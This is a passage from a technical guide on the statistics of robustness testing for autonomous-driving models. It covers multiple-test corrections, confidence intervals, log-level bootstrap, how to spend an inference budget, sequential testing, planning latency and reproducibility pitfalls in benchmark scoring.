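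### Correcting for many tests

If eight perturbations had no effect at all and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one had a p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%. The tester sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. Here is the method applied to *Lost in Fog*:

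| Condition | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 70 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.0063 | Yes |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0071 | Yes |
| Heavy fog | 0.001 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| Light fog | 0.006 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 0.020 | 0.0125 | No |
| Brightness | 0.025 | – | No |
| Darkness | 0.058 | – | No |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 0.637 | – | No |

Six conditions have a p-value below 0.05, and four of them remain significant after Holm's correction. The older Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/8 = 0.00625, which leaves light fog undecided because its exact p-value could be on either side of that threshold. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, and all six conditions remain significant under it. An engineer deciding which conditions to examine more closely can use Benjamini–Hochberg,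 but a published claim that fog harms a model should remain significant under Holm's correction.

The correction has to cover every test the researcher ran, including those that don't appear in the paper. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, corrects across all pairs of models for this reason. A benchmark with 23 models has 253 pairs, and without correction about 13 of them would differ at the 5% level even if all the models were equally good. In driving, Mallak and Maalouf combine Holm's method with paired tests on matched routes and seeds.

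### Success rates on a few routes

For a success rate p on n routes, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model completes 70% of Bench2Drive's 220 routes, the 95% confidence interval for its completion rate is about ±6 points, from 64% to 76%. With the same rate on only ten routes, the interval is about ±28 points.

With ten routes, however, the formula itself is unreliable. It assumes that the measured rates from repeated tests form a bell curve around the true rate, and it estimates the curve's width from the measured rate. A car that completes nine of ten routes gets an upper limit of 109%. One that completes all ten gets an interval of zero width, as if its success were certain. If the true rate is 70%, the interval misses it in 16% of ten-route tests instead of the intended 5%.

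Wilson's interval avoids these problems by including every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. For seven successes in ten trials it runs from 40% to 89%, and for ten in ten it runs from 72% to 100%.

*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) publishes success rates for each of the benchmark's 44 scenario types, each based on five routes. A rate of 60% has a Wilson interval from 23% to 88%. Different families of planners broadly agree on which types are hard, such as accidents, parking exits and making way for emergency vehicles. That agreement is stronger evidence than any single rate, but it shows only that these particular routes are difficult, because all the planners drove the same five per type. Other routes of the same type could be easier.

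Even 220 routes are few for comparing two success rates. Without pairing, detecting a fall from 70% to 65% with 80% power takes about 1,370 routes per condition. With 220, a tester can reliably detect only falls of about 13 percentage points or more.

Pairing helps here too, because only the routes on which the two runs disagree carry information about the difference. Suppose a car completes 154 of 220 routes in clear weather and 142 in fog. It fails on 20 routes only in fog and on 8 only in clear weather. If fog made no difference, each of these 28 failures would be equally likely to occur in either condition, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur 3.6% of the time (p = 0.036). An unpaired test of the same two success rates gives a p-value of 0.22.

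### Resampling whole logs

All the standard errors above assume independent scenarios, but samples from the same drive aren't independent. A common solution is the bootstrap, which estimates how much a score would vary by drawing new test sets from the existing one. Fu and colleagues draw 136 logs at random, with replacement, from navtest's 136, so some logs appear several times and others not at all. They keep all the samples from each log they draw, recalculate the score, and repeat this 5,000 times. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the 95% confidence interval.

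Resampling individual frames makes the interval too narrow. A draw of 12,146 frames would include about 89 frames from almost every log, so the mix of drives would hardly change between draws. The interval would leave out the main source of uncertainty, which is the choice of drives in the benchmark.

Two planners with similar scores show how much correlation within logs increases the standard error on navtest. *SUV* reports a standard deviation of 17.84 points across samples for one planner, which would give a standard error of 17.84/√12,146 = 0.16 points if the samples were independent. For the other planner, DriveBase+, Fu and colleagues resampled logs and got an interval from 90.51 to 92.02, which implies a standard error of 0.39 points, 2.4 times as large. By the formula for correlated samples, this ratio corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05 within a log and an effective sample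 size of about 2,100 scenarios.

Evaluations of language models have the same problem. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Treating navtest's samples as independent would make the standard error 58% too small.

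With few recordings, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow even when the researcher resamples whole recordings, and one unusual drive can shift the result. In *Language2Drive* (2026), the intervals for NAVSIM are based on 19 recordings, and on only 13 for one subset. The bootstrap also can't produce an event that never occurred in the data. In *PlanContext* (2026), a benchmark of 23 driving models, three models scored exactly zero overall in all 10,000 resamples, so their intervals have zero width, like that of the car with ten successes out of ten.

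Testers can also resample logs for a paired comparison, by calculating the difference between two models on every sample and then resampling the logs with those differences. ReCogDrive-8B, which Fu and colleagues found to be the best earlier model, scored 90.91, which lies inside the interval around DriveBase+'s score of 91.27. But the paired difference is 0.36 points, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.60, so DriveBase+ is slightly better on this kind of drive. If the scores of ReCogDrive-8B vary about as much across logs as those of DriveBase+, an unpaired comparison would need roughly 20 times as many logs to be equally precise.

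### Ten model families under one protocol

Fu and colleagues' benchmark, *GWMDriveVLA*, tests ten families of driving VLAs and one planner without a language model. Each model keeps its own network and inputs, but all get the same damaged images and scoring. The benchmark scores one sampled plan per model in each scenario and gives unusable plans a zero. The researchers fixed their decision rules in advance and chose their own training recipes using 4,000 samples from 119 other logs.

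Their intervals account for the choice of logs but not for random variation between training runs, and Fu and colleagues did not adjust them for the large number of comparisons. Evaluating models under a common protocol is still clearly better than comparing published scores. When the researchers evaluated the released weights themselves, the scores differed from the published ones by up to 0.46 points, a large difference given that the five best earlier models are only 0.83 points apart.

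Some papers report PDMS the way minADE₆ is reported, counting only whichever of six plans scores best against the correct answer. Fu and colleagues measured how much this raises the score by running each model with six seeds.

| Model | Gain from picking the best of six | Largest difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| DriveBase | 1.34 | 0.13 |
| ReCogDrive-2B | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| DriveWAM | 1.00 | 0.11 |
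| WAM-Flow | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| AutoVLA | 0.15 | 0.06 |

DriveBase is a smaller predecessor of DriveBase+. DriveWAM, the planner without a language model, ranked fifth among the earlier models with 90.08 points. If the best of its six plans were selected, it would score about 91.1 points and move ahead of the other four. AutoVLA gains little from this selection because its default settings produce nearly the same plan every time, but its published best-of-several result was 3.00 points above its single-plan score.

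Much of the gain comes from the gates in PDMS, which can turn a shift of a few centimetres into a score of zero. In one scene, six plans from DriveBase+ were within half a metre of each other. Two scored about 87, and the other four scored 0 because they left the drivable area. The average score is 29, but picking the best plan gives about 87. For this planner, 42% of the gain came from the 1.2% of navtest scenes in which the best and worst plans were less than a metre apart but differed by at least 50 points.

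A car can't pick its plan this way, because it doesn't know the correct answer. The result shows that the model can produce a good plan, but a robustness test has to measure the plan the car would follow. Picking the best plan could also hide a drop in performance. If fog reduced the share of good plans in a scene from 90% to 50%, the chance of at least one good plan in six would fall only from almost 100% to 98%.

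**Reversed rankings.** To find out whether the best models on clean images are also the best on damaged ones, Fu and colleagues ranked 11 models under each condition and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Eleven models make 55 pairs.

| Condition | Reversed pairs | τ |
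|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4 | 0.85 |
| Overexposure | 4 | 0.85 |
| Dimming | 5 | 0.82 |
| Motion blur | 5 | 0.82 |
| Blur | 6 | 0.78 |
| JPEG compression | 8 | 0.71 |
| Fog | 10 | 0.64 |
| Rain | 11 | 0.60 |
| Snow | 17 | 0.38 |

Several models were almost tied on clean images, so chance could account for some of the reversals, but not the largest ones. AutoVLA fell from 89.48 points to 56.87 in snow, and from sixth place to last. ReCogDrive-2B was 0.2 points ahead of Qwen-Drive on clean images and 3.8 points behind it in snow. A tester who selects a model for a snowy region by its clean score could easily pick the wrong one.

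A published ranking should therefore include some measure of its uncertainty. One way to measure this is to rank the models again in every bootstrap resample. DriveBase had the highest average over the nine corruptions, but it came first in only 77% of the resamples. Another way is to test the differences between models in adjacent places. In *PlanContext*, none of these differences from second to seventh place was distinguishable from zero. The second and seventh models may still differ, because five small differences can add up to one that a test would detect.

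**Gray images and reinforcement learning.** Fu and colleagues also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model that has already learned to imitate human drivers is rewarded for high-scoring plans. A negative change in the drop means that the drop became smaller, so the model became more robust.

| Model | Clean PDMS before and after | Change in drop, blur and dimming | Change in drop, three other corruptions |
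|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Drive | 87.95 → 90.50 | −1.04 | −1.21 |
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.36 → 90.71 | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.05 (not significant) |
| DriveBase | 86.82 → 91.05 | +0.46 | +0.27 (not significant) |
| NoRD | 76.57 → 85.80 | +0.60 | +0.47 |

All four models improved on clean images, but robustness increased in some cases and decreased in others. DriveBase had gained robustness from training on blurred and dimmed images, then lost part of it after reinforcement learning.

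NoRD's result looks worse than it is, because its average score on damaged images rose from 75.88 before reinforcement learning to 84.59 after. Its visual reliance, the loss in score when plain gray replaces every image, also rose by 17.7 points. The model had started to use its cameras more, so camera failures could lower its score more. Visual reliance rose in all seven pairs of models that Fu and colleagues compared, and the drop in score on damaged images tended to increase most in the pairs where reliance increased most.

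The gray-image test probably overstates how much a model gains from its cameras. DriveBase+ scored 53.0 on gray images, but *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports 66.4 on the same split for a small network that plans only from the car's own state. A model trained with camera images seems to drive worse on gray ones than a model that never had a camera. Measured against the small network, DriveBase+ gains about 25 points from its cameras, rather than the 38 that its visual reliance suggests.

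Training randomness also affects scores more on gray images. Two training runs of DriveBase+ differed by 0.06 points on clean images but by 3.1 on gray ones. Two models can therefore appear to rely on vision to different degrees only because of their training seeds.

### Significant differences and important ones

Statistical significance depends on the number of scenarios as well as the size of the effect. With enough scenarios, even a one-millimetre rise in ADE would be significant. A tester can decide beforehand how large a difference must be to matter, then compare the whole interval with that margin.

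Suppose a tester of Alpamayo 1 sets the margin at 0.15 metres. The rises reported in *Lost in Fog* and their p-values imply the following intervals, before any correction for multiple tests.

| Condition | Rise in ADE, 95% interval | Significant at 5% | Compared with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.02 to 0.10 m | Yes | Below |
| Darkness | 0.00 to 0.10 m | No | Below |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 0.09 to 0.21 m | Yes | Undecided |
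| Noise, σ = 70 | 0.23 to 0.37 m | Yes | Above |

Light fog and darkness have almost the same interval, but only one of the two effects is statistically significant. Both are too small to matter when measured against the margin. For noise of σ = 50, the tester needs more clips even though the p-value is less than one in a million.

The margin is only useful if the score reflects what matters on the road. Zhu and colleagues constructed 42 pairs of plans that were nearly identical on every PDMS term, but one plan in each pair drove against the lane direction, for 8.8 metres on average. The mean difference in PDMS was 0.002 points out of 100. PDMS ignores driving direction, so adding scenarios would not make it detect this fault. Reinforcement learning raised PDMS by several points in both ReCogDrive models, but their plans complied less with lane direction and became less smooth.

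For safety, the share of plans that fail outright can be more useful than the mean score. With a strong blur of radius 6, 7.8% of ReCogDrive-8B's plans scored zero, compared with 4.7% of DriveBase+'s, a difference of 3.1 percentage points (interval 2.4 to 3.9). Even on clean images, 3.3% of DriveBase+'s plans scored zero, about half because of a collision and half because the car left the drivable area.

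Rare failures cause the opposite problem, because a difference that would matter a great deal on the road can fail to reach significance. When Li and colleagues tested their planner MOVER on nuScenes, it had 18 collisions in 15,357 checks, and a version that gave every part of the scene equal weight had 29. MOVER's count is 38% lower, but the p-value is 0.14, and they treat the result only as a sign of the direction of the effect. If the true reduction is that large and the collisions are independent, detecting it with 80% power would take about three times as many checks.

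## Spending a limited inference budget

A tester with a fixed number of GPU-hours has to divide them among scenarios, conditions and repeats. The number of trials that fit in those hours depends mainly on whether the test is open or closed loop.

### What a trial costs

Alpamayo 1 takes 8 to 15 seconds per open-loop trial on an A100, so the 17,964 trials of *Lost in Fog* take 40 to 75 GPU-hours. Priyadershi and Frtunikj put the main study at 40 hours and the runs without explanations at another 20. If those 20 hours cover the same number of trials, the model takes about 4 seconds to produce a plan alone and 8 to produce one with an explanation, so generating explanations uses about half of the main study's compute.

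Published running times for closed-loop suites are rare, but *AutoAgent0* (2026) gives some for Fail2Drive's 200 routes. A planner called SparseDriveV2 took 51.6 hours for one pass over the routes, or 15.5 minutes per route, for about a minute of simulated driving each. That run did not use the paper's supervisor, which checks driving models' plans against rules and queries a VLM for an alternative when none passes. One route took as long as 116 of Alpamayo 1's open-loop trials, although the models and GPUs differ. At 15.5 minutes per route, nine conditions would take 464 hours, and three seeds of each would take 58 days if the routes ran one after another.

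At the same pace, even Bench2Drive's 220 short routes would take about 57 hours. In 2022, one evaluation on CARLA's official leaderboard took over 100 hours, according to *TransFuser* (2022), and each team had 200 hours a month, enough for one complete evaluation. Bench2Drive cut the routes to about 150 metres to reduce this burden, as *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes. The PlanT 2.0 model doesn't use camera images, so testing it takes much less compute. Its main experiments could therefore use CARLA's 20 validation routes, which average 12.4 kilometres.

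At the other extreme, a large VLA can need 200 plans for a 20-second drive. The 40 hours used to run almost 18,000 open-loop trials of Alpamayo 1 would therefore be enough for about 90 drives, not counting the time needed to run the simulator.

A smaller model allows more test runs on the same budget. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only model that scores higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim with 68 million parameters, less than 1% as many as Alpamayo 1. It trains in under a day on eight H100 GPUs, or less than 192 GPU-hours. The nine-condition test above would take more than twice as many GPU-hours, though on slower GPUs.

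### New scenarios or more repeats

Suppose a tester measures the drop on S scenarios and repeats each measurement R times with new seeds. The measured drops vary for two reasons. Fog harms the model more in some scenarios than in others, with a variance of τ² between scenarios, and the result for any one scenario changes between repeats, with a variance of ω². Averaging R repeats reduces only the second variance, while averaging over scenarios reduces both:

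variance of the mean drop = (τ² + ω²/R)/S

If the budget allows N = S × R measurements in total, replacing S with N/R gives

variance = (Rτ² + ω²)/N

This variance grows with R, so one run on each scenario is the best choice. A repeat samples only one of the two kinds of variation, whereas a new scenario samples both. If τ² and ω² are equal, running a third of the scenarios three times each doubles the variance.

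The result changes if scenarios are expensive to prepare, for instance because someone has to reconstruct a street in 3D. Let a be the cost of preparing a scenario and c the cost of one repeat, including all the trials it needs. The total cost is S(a + cR), and for a fixed total the variance is proportional to

(τ² + ω²/R) × (a + cR)

Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives

R = √(aω²/(cτ²))

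For example, suppose preparation takes ten minutes of computing and the two variances are equal. Nine open-loop trials at 8 seconds each take 72 seconds, so the best R is √(600/72), or about 3, though anything from two to five repeats gives a variance within 6% of the minimum. Nine closed-loop routes at 15.5 minutes each take about 140 minutes, so the best R is about 0.3, which in practice means one run.

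All of this assumes that the scenarios are independent and that each has its own seed, unlike in *Lost in Fog*.

### Four ways to spend 18,000 trials

The table compares four designs with almost the same number of trials. It assumes τ² and ω² are both 0.5 square metres. Their sum, 1, is close to the variance of about 0.96 implied by the p-value for light fog, but the even split is a guess because *Lost in Fog* has no repeats. The last column gives the chance of detecting a true rise in ADE of 0.06 metres at the 5% significance level.

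| Design | Scenarios | Conditions, including clean | Runs of each | Standard error | Chance of detecting 0.06 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1,996 | 9 | 1 | 0.022 m | 76% |
| Repeated | 665 | 9 | 3 | 0.032 m | 47% |
| Narrow | 1,996 | 3 | 3 | 0.018 m | 91% |
| Two clean runs | 1,796 | 9 | 1, but 2 for clean | 0.022 m | 78% |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj used the broad design. It covers eight perturbations and leaves enough clips to break the results down by driving situation, but it can't distinguish a clip on which the model is consistently fragile from one on which it happened to sample a bad output.

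The repeated design can do that for every condition, but it misses small effects more often than it finds them. It also leaves fewer clips in each category. Based on the counts in the follow-up by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, a random third of the clips would include about 71 of lane keeping and 59 of passing, both below the minimum of 100 clips in *Lost in Fog*.

The narrow design has the smallest standard error but tests only two perturbations. It suits a tester who already knows which two matter, and it can't show how the model's error grows with severity. It also makes sense only if no more scenarios are available, because with one run of each condition, the same budget would cover 5,988 clips and reduce the standard error to 0.013 metres. The dataset behind *Lost in Fog* contains 1,700 hours of driving, so more clips are probably available.

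The design with two clean runs seems the best general choice. All eight comparisons use the clean result, so a second clean run makes each of them more precise. If the clean and perturbed trials contribute equally to ω², this gain slightly outweighs the loss of 200 scenarios. The tester also learns how often the explanation and the path change when only the seed changes.

Some repeats of the perturbed trials are still necessary, because fog may change how much the model's answers vary. With one run per condition, the tester can estimate only the sum of τ² and ω². That is enough to calculate the standard error of the mean drop, but not to choose R for the next study or judge a single clip. One run per condition is also not enough for a measure such as the share of changed explanations, because random variation between runs raises that share in every scenario. Adding scenarios makes the estimate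 more precise but does not remove this upward bias.

Running 200 of the clips three times under all nine conditions would add 3,600 trials, or 8 GPU-hours. This would estimate ω² for each perturbation to within about 14%, or somewhat less precisely if a few clips vary wildly. The tester should draw these clips at random, since hard clips may well be noisier than easy ones.

### Small development subsets

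During development, a team may want to compare dozens of versions of a model, too many to run the full suite on each. *AutoAgent0* used a small subset to compare six values of the score threshold below which its supervisor rejects plans. The subset had 34 routes, one randomly drawn pair from each of Fail2Drive's 17 scenario families. At 15.5 minutes per route, testing all six thresholds takes roughly 53 hours, about as long as testing one threshold on all 200 routes.

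A threshold of 0.43 gave the most completed routes, 30 of 34. The strictest threshold, 0.84, gave 22, with 12 timeouts. A gap of eight routes is good evidence against the strictest setting. But thresholds of 0.40 and 0.45 gave 29 and 28 completed routes, and differences of one or two routes are too small to show which of the three is best. The researchers excluded their calibration routes when they compared the supervisor with six alternatives, so choosing the threshold on those routes didn't inflate their own method's results.

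A subset can also match the full suite by luck. Suppose a model completes 160 of Bench2Drive's 220 routes, or 72.7%. About 15% of random sets of 44 routes would give exactly the same rate, so a match for one model is weak evidence that the subset is representative. Another model could fail on different routes, and the subset may not match its overall rate. Even a subset that matches the clean success rate may not show the same drop in fog as the full suite.

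For open-loop suites with many frames per log, randomly thinning the frames is safer. Taking 20 frames from each of navtest's 136 logs leaves 2,720 samples, 22% of the total. At the within-log correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier, the effective sample size falls from 2,240 to about 1,400, so the standard error grows by only 27%. Keeping all the frames from 22% of the logs would roughly double the error, so it is better to thin frames than to drop logs.

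### Choosing informative scenarios

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where it estimates a pupil's ability from the questions they get right. Applied to driving, it gives each model an ability θ and each scenario a difficulty b and a discrimination k, which measures how sharply the scenario separates strong models from weak ones:

probability of success = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − b)))

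The information that a scenario provides about θ is k² × P(1 − P), where P is the probability of success, and it peaks at P = 0.5. For the same k, a scenario that the model passes 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much information as one it passes half the time. A tester who knows the difficulties from earlier models can therefore skip most of the very easy and very hard scenarios and still estimate a new model's ability well.

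KE:SAI is exploring the method for another purpose, combining results from several datasets. A plain average implicitly sets how much each task counts, and a model's rank can depend on the mix of tasks.

Selecting routes with IRT is riskier for robustness tests. Suppose almost every model brakes for a pedestrian on one route in clear weather, but only half do in fog. The route looks uninformative on clean results, so the tester would drop the route that best shows the effect of fog. To avoid this, the tester has to estimate route difficulty separately under each perturbation, which requires perturbed runs of many models. With 20 models, the success rate on a single route has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, and models that share training data provide less information than the same number of independent models.

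The formula also assumes that one number describes a model's ability. Fu and colleagues' results in snow, where AutoVLA fell from sixth place to last, suggest that at least two are needed. An ability score also doesn't give a failure rate, so a tester who wants to know how often the car crashes in fog still needs a random sample of foggy scenarios. It's sensible to keep a random sample alongside any selected set.

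### Stopping early

Testers can also save runs by stopping once the answer is clear, if they use a valid sequential test, which sets a stricter threshold in advance. With five checks, for example, the difference has to exceed 2.41 standard errors at one of them, rather than 1.96. The stricter threshold is needed because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If fog had no effect and a tester checked the p-value 20 times at equal intervals, stopping when it fell below 0.05, that chance would be about 25% instead of 5%.

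For a decision about failure rates, Wald's sequential probability ratio test is simple enough to run by hand. Suppose a failure rate in fog of 1% is acceptable and one of 3% is not, and the tester allows a 5% chance of error either way. The tester keeps a running total:

- each failure adds ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10
- each success subtracts ln(0.99/0.97) = 0.0204

The tester rejects the model if the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and accepts it if the total reaches −2.94. A model that never fails passes after 145 scenarios, and three failures in the first 20 scenarios are enough to reject a model. On average, the test takes about 290 scenarios if the true failure rate is 1% and 200 if it is 3%. A test with a fixed number of scenarios would need about 500.

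If the suite is sorted by log, three failures in a row may all come from the same misjudged junction, so the tester should shuffle the scenarios. Where a log contributes many frames, the tester should count the log as the unit rather than each frame.

Stopping a closed-loop test early can bias the success rate when many routes run in parallel, because the quick routes finish first. In *AutoAgent0*, 19 of the 200 routes driven by SparseDriveV2 timed out at the 180-second limit, and the planner's average success rate over three seeds was 63.4%. If a tester had stopped before those 19 routes finished, the success rate among the other 181 would have been about 70%. A perturbation that makes cars hesitate would produce more timeouts, so the tester should wait for every route that has started.

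Early stopping also exaggerates effects. With a variance of 1 and a first check after 400 clips, the standard error is 0.05 metres, and the test stops only if the observed rise exceeds 0.12 metres. If the true rise is 0.06 metres, every test that stops at this point overestimates it by a factor of at least two. Sequential tests are therefore much better suited to deciding whether a model passes than to measuring how much its performance drops.

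Keeping complete logs has none of these drawbacks. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' correction to Bench2Drive's comfort score can be applied to logged trajectories without repeating the drives. Rescoring from logs can fix any fault in the scoring, but not one that changed how the car drove.

### The AlpaSim challenge

In the 2026 AlpaSim challenge, the organisers rather than the teams pay for closed-loop testing. Each team submits its model in a software container, and the organisers run it on hidden scenes. They also provide smaller validation sets for local use.

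Computing is still scarce, so the rules limit submissions. According to NVIDIA, each team gets three official submissions per calendar month, shared between the two tracks. Unused submissions expire, and a submission counts even if its evaluation fails. From the reopening on 9 September to the last deadline on 16 November, a team could make at most nine. Evaluations on the larger track, which uses NVIDIA's own dataset, may take nearly ten times as long as before because the final suite is bigger. The limit also has a statistical benefit, since a team with hundreds of attempts could tune its model to the hidden scenes or keep submitting until it got a lucky run.

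The organisers repeat runs only for entries where a repeat could change the outcome. To reduce variance, at least the top three teams in each track get extra runs, one on the larger track and two on the nuPlan track. This departs from the rule of preferring new scenarios to repeats, but it is reasonable once every hidden scene is in use. The gain in precision is modest. If τ² and ω² were equal, going from one run to three would shrink the standard error by 18%, so an interval 300 points wide, like those of Shu and colleagues' entries, would narrow to about 245. On the larger track, the organisers also switch on a diffusion model called Harmonizer for the final runs only, so a difference between a team's initial and final scores there could come from Harmonizer as well as from chance.

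Models must fit into 16 GiB of graphics memory and should ideally produce ten plans a second. The memory limit alone excludes Alpamayo 1 in its usual form, because its 10.5 billion parameters take up 19.6 GiB at two bytes each. Rounding them to one byte each would make them fit, but it changes the model, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj leave open whether compressed versions are as robust as the original. A robustness result for the full model may therefore not apply to the version that fits into a car's memory.

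### Plans that arrive too late

NAVSIM's score doesn't depend on how long a model takes to plan, which KE:SAI regards as a serious gap. Many closed-loop tests have the same gap because the simulator pauses while the model plans. In *AutoAgent0*, the simulator pauses while the VLM looks for a way out, which took a median of 4.18 seconds. A car at 50 km/h would travel 58 metres in that time. *AutoAgent0* states that its safety gains don't show that the system would protect a car during such a delay.

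Whether a robustness score should count late plans depends on what happens to them. *DriveMamba* (2026) lists three sizes of a planner called DriveTransformer:

| Size | Time per plan | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 93.8 ms | 45.0 |
| Base | 139.6 ms | 60.5 |
| Large | 221.6 ms | 68.2 |

If a plan that takes more than 100 milliseconds counts as a failure, only the small model passes and the ranking reverses. A real car would more likely keep following its previous plan until the new one is ready. The large model would then act on images between 0.22 and 0.44 seconds old, which might lower its score by a few points or, in an emergency, cause a collision. The result also depends on the hardware, since a faster GPU could bring all three models under the limit.

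A strict deadline can make a robustness test meaningless. Alpamayo 1 takes at least 8 seconds on an A100 to plan the next 6.4 seconds of driving, so the period it plans for is over before the plan is ready. It would fail every trial, with or without fog, so the measured drop in performance would be zero. Even Alpamayo 2 Edge, which NVIDIA built for use in the car, would miss a 100-millisecond deadline.

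Ignoring how long the model takes to produce a plan is equally unsatisfactory, because a perturbation can change that time. If fog makes Alpamayo 2 Edge write its optional explanations more often, its plans will arrive later when the road is hard to see. A simulator that waits for each plan won't show this delay.

It seems best to measure the two effects separately. A tester can run the closed-loop test once with a simulator that waits for each plan and once with plans that take effect only when they are ready, on hardware that the report names. The performance drop in the first run shows how much fog harms the plans themselves, and any additional drop in the second shows the effect of the delay. If there is no budget for the second run, the time per plan under each condition is still worth recording, since this requires no extra inference. The slowest 5% of plans matter more than the average.

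## Reporting results so that others can reproduce them

A reader who wants to check a robustness result may have one of three aims:

- to rerun the same code on the same data and get the same number
- to rebuild the test from its published description and get nearly the same number
- to test the same claim on new scenarios and reach the same conclusion

To rerun a test, a reader needs the code, the model's weights, the scenarios and the software environment. To rebuild the test, they need a description that specifies every important choice, and a noise floor for judging whether their results are close enough to the original. To repeat the test on new scenarios, they need to know how the researchers chose theirs and how uncertain the original result was.

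Other researchers may be able to reproduce a model's score from its released weights but not reproduce its training. When Fu and colleagues ran the released weights of AutoVLA, they got a PDMS of 89.57 on navtest, close to the published 89.11. But they could not reproduce the model by training it. Their version of the first training stage scored 77.95, and they had nothing to compare this with because AutoVLA's developers had not released the weights from that stage. They did not run the second stage.

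Even a correct result will vary on new scenarios. In *Lost in Fog*, light fog raised the ADE by 0.06 metres, with a standard error of 0.022. If another team repeats the comparison on 1,996 new clips, the difference between the two results has a standard error of 0.022 × √2 = 0.031 metres, so the second result could easily lie between 0.00 and 0.12 metres. Even if the true rise is 0.06, about a quarter of such repeats would find no significant effect, so a repeat that finds none doesn't contradict the original.

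### Software versions are part of the result

In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the same NAVSIM scoring code with two sets of installed libraries. With one set, a planner that ignores all other road users scored higher than a human driver.

The score was the extended PDM Score (EPDMS) of NAVSIM v2.2, which also checks driving direction. The older installation had version 1.23.4 of NumPy, Python's main numerical library, and the newer one had 2.0.2. They also had different versions of OpenBLAS, which carries out NumPy's matrix calculations. The table shows the scores on NavHard's 450 recorded scenes. Ignore-All drives straight ahead as if the road were empty, LTFV6 is a learned planner, and PDM-Closed is a rule-based one.

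| Planner | Older libraries | Newer libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore-All | 81.8 | 12.5 |
| Human driver | 78.8 | 98.8 |
| LTFV6 | 75.7 | 81.2 |
| PDM-Closed | 75.5 | 87.6 |

The fault arises when the scorer simulates a plan:

1. The scorer estimates the car's speeds from the planned positions by solving a set of equations.
2. With the older libraries, the solution can be absurd. In one case, the starting speed came out as −491 metres per second instead of about 12.5.
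3. The simulated car then ends up kilometres from the road. The recorded human path goes through the same calculation, so it also fails the checks for road area, direction and lane keeping.
4. NAVSIM forgives a planner for failing a check that the human driver failed too, because the human may have had a good reason. Nearly every failure on these three checks therefore becomes a pass.

The collision checks still count, but a car that is kilometres away rarely hits anything. Across all of navtest, the simulated path of Ignore-All strayed from its plan by a median of 68 kilometres, and the human's by 7 kilometres. Ignore-All failed the collision check in 4.9% of scenes and the human in 10.7%. Ignore-All probably beat the human because its car ended up even further from the traffic.

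Rerunning the test doesn't reveal the problem. Wei and colleagues scored one planner twice and got exactly the same result in every scene. The problem also appeared in all 32 scenes they tried on a fresh installation set up from NAVSIM's public instructions.

They draw no conclusion about the official leaderboard, and they can't tell how many published scores are affected because papers rarely name these libraries. They rescored one published set of NavHard plans and got 41.74 with the newer installation, which matches the published 41.7, and 0 with the older one.

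Results can depend on the processor, so even a list of version numbers may not be enough to reproduce them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, regenerated a published file of training labels produced by NAVSIM's scoring code. On an older Intel processor, all but ten of 103,288 scenes matched the file exactly. On a newer one, with the same code and settings, none of 4,992 scenes matched. OpenBLAS selects different routines for different processors, and when the researchers forced it to use the older processor's routine, 4,991 of the 4,992 scenes matched. Since October 2024, NAVSIM users had been reporting scores that depended on the machine, and one of them solved the problem by switching computers.

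A report should include the full list of installed packages and the processor type. Before every evaluation, testers can also score two planners, one that replays the recorded human path and a blind one that ignores other road users. If the blind planner scores higher, the scorer is probably faulty. Wei and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of blind planners, along with how often a failure was forgiven and counted as a pass.

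### What a report should contain

A report should identify every scenario and explain every exclusion. Of HUGSIM's 436 scenarios, 16 can't run with the released code. A component of the simulator rejects 15 of them, and the file for the other contains an invalid starting speed. Zhang and colleagues excluded the same 16 for every planner. Their results by dataset imply an average score of 25.9 for VLG-Drive over the remaining 420 scenarios. A group that counted the 16 as failures would get 24.9 for the same drives, and readers could mistake the one-point difference for a difference between planners.

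Publishing the perturbation code, with its settings and random seeds, prevents two groups from using the same name for different perturbations. Researchers also have to report where in the pipeline the code runs, because shrinking an image after blurring it weakens the blur.

A revision number or a checksum identifies a model's weights. The model's name is not enough, because developers can update the files without renaming the model. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. The decoding settings and seeds belong in the same record as this identifier. The software of Fu and colleagues writes such a record for every run.

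Readers can tell whether retries have inflated the score if the report states how many trials were attempted, failed and retried. Suppose a car completes 70% of its runs in clear weather and 50% in fog, failures are random, and the test harness repeats each failed run once. If the report counts only the last attempt, the success rates rise to 91% and 75%, and the drop in fog shrinks from 20 points to 16.

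The report should also say what happened to unusable answers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one planner gave an unreadable answer in 18 of 8,561 steps, and the researchers replaced each with a plan to continue at constant speed. Because the paper gives the number, readers can see that it is too small to matter. Zhang and colleagues also disclose that they fixed an error in the simulator's code and reran the two drives it had affected.

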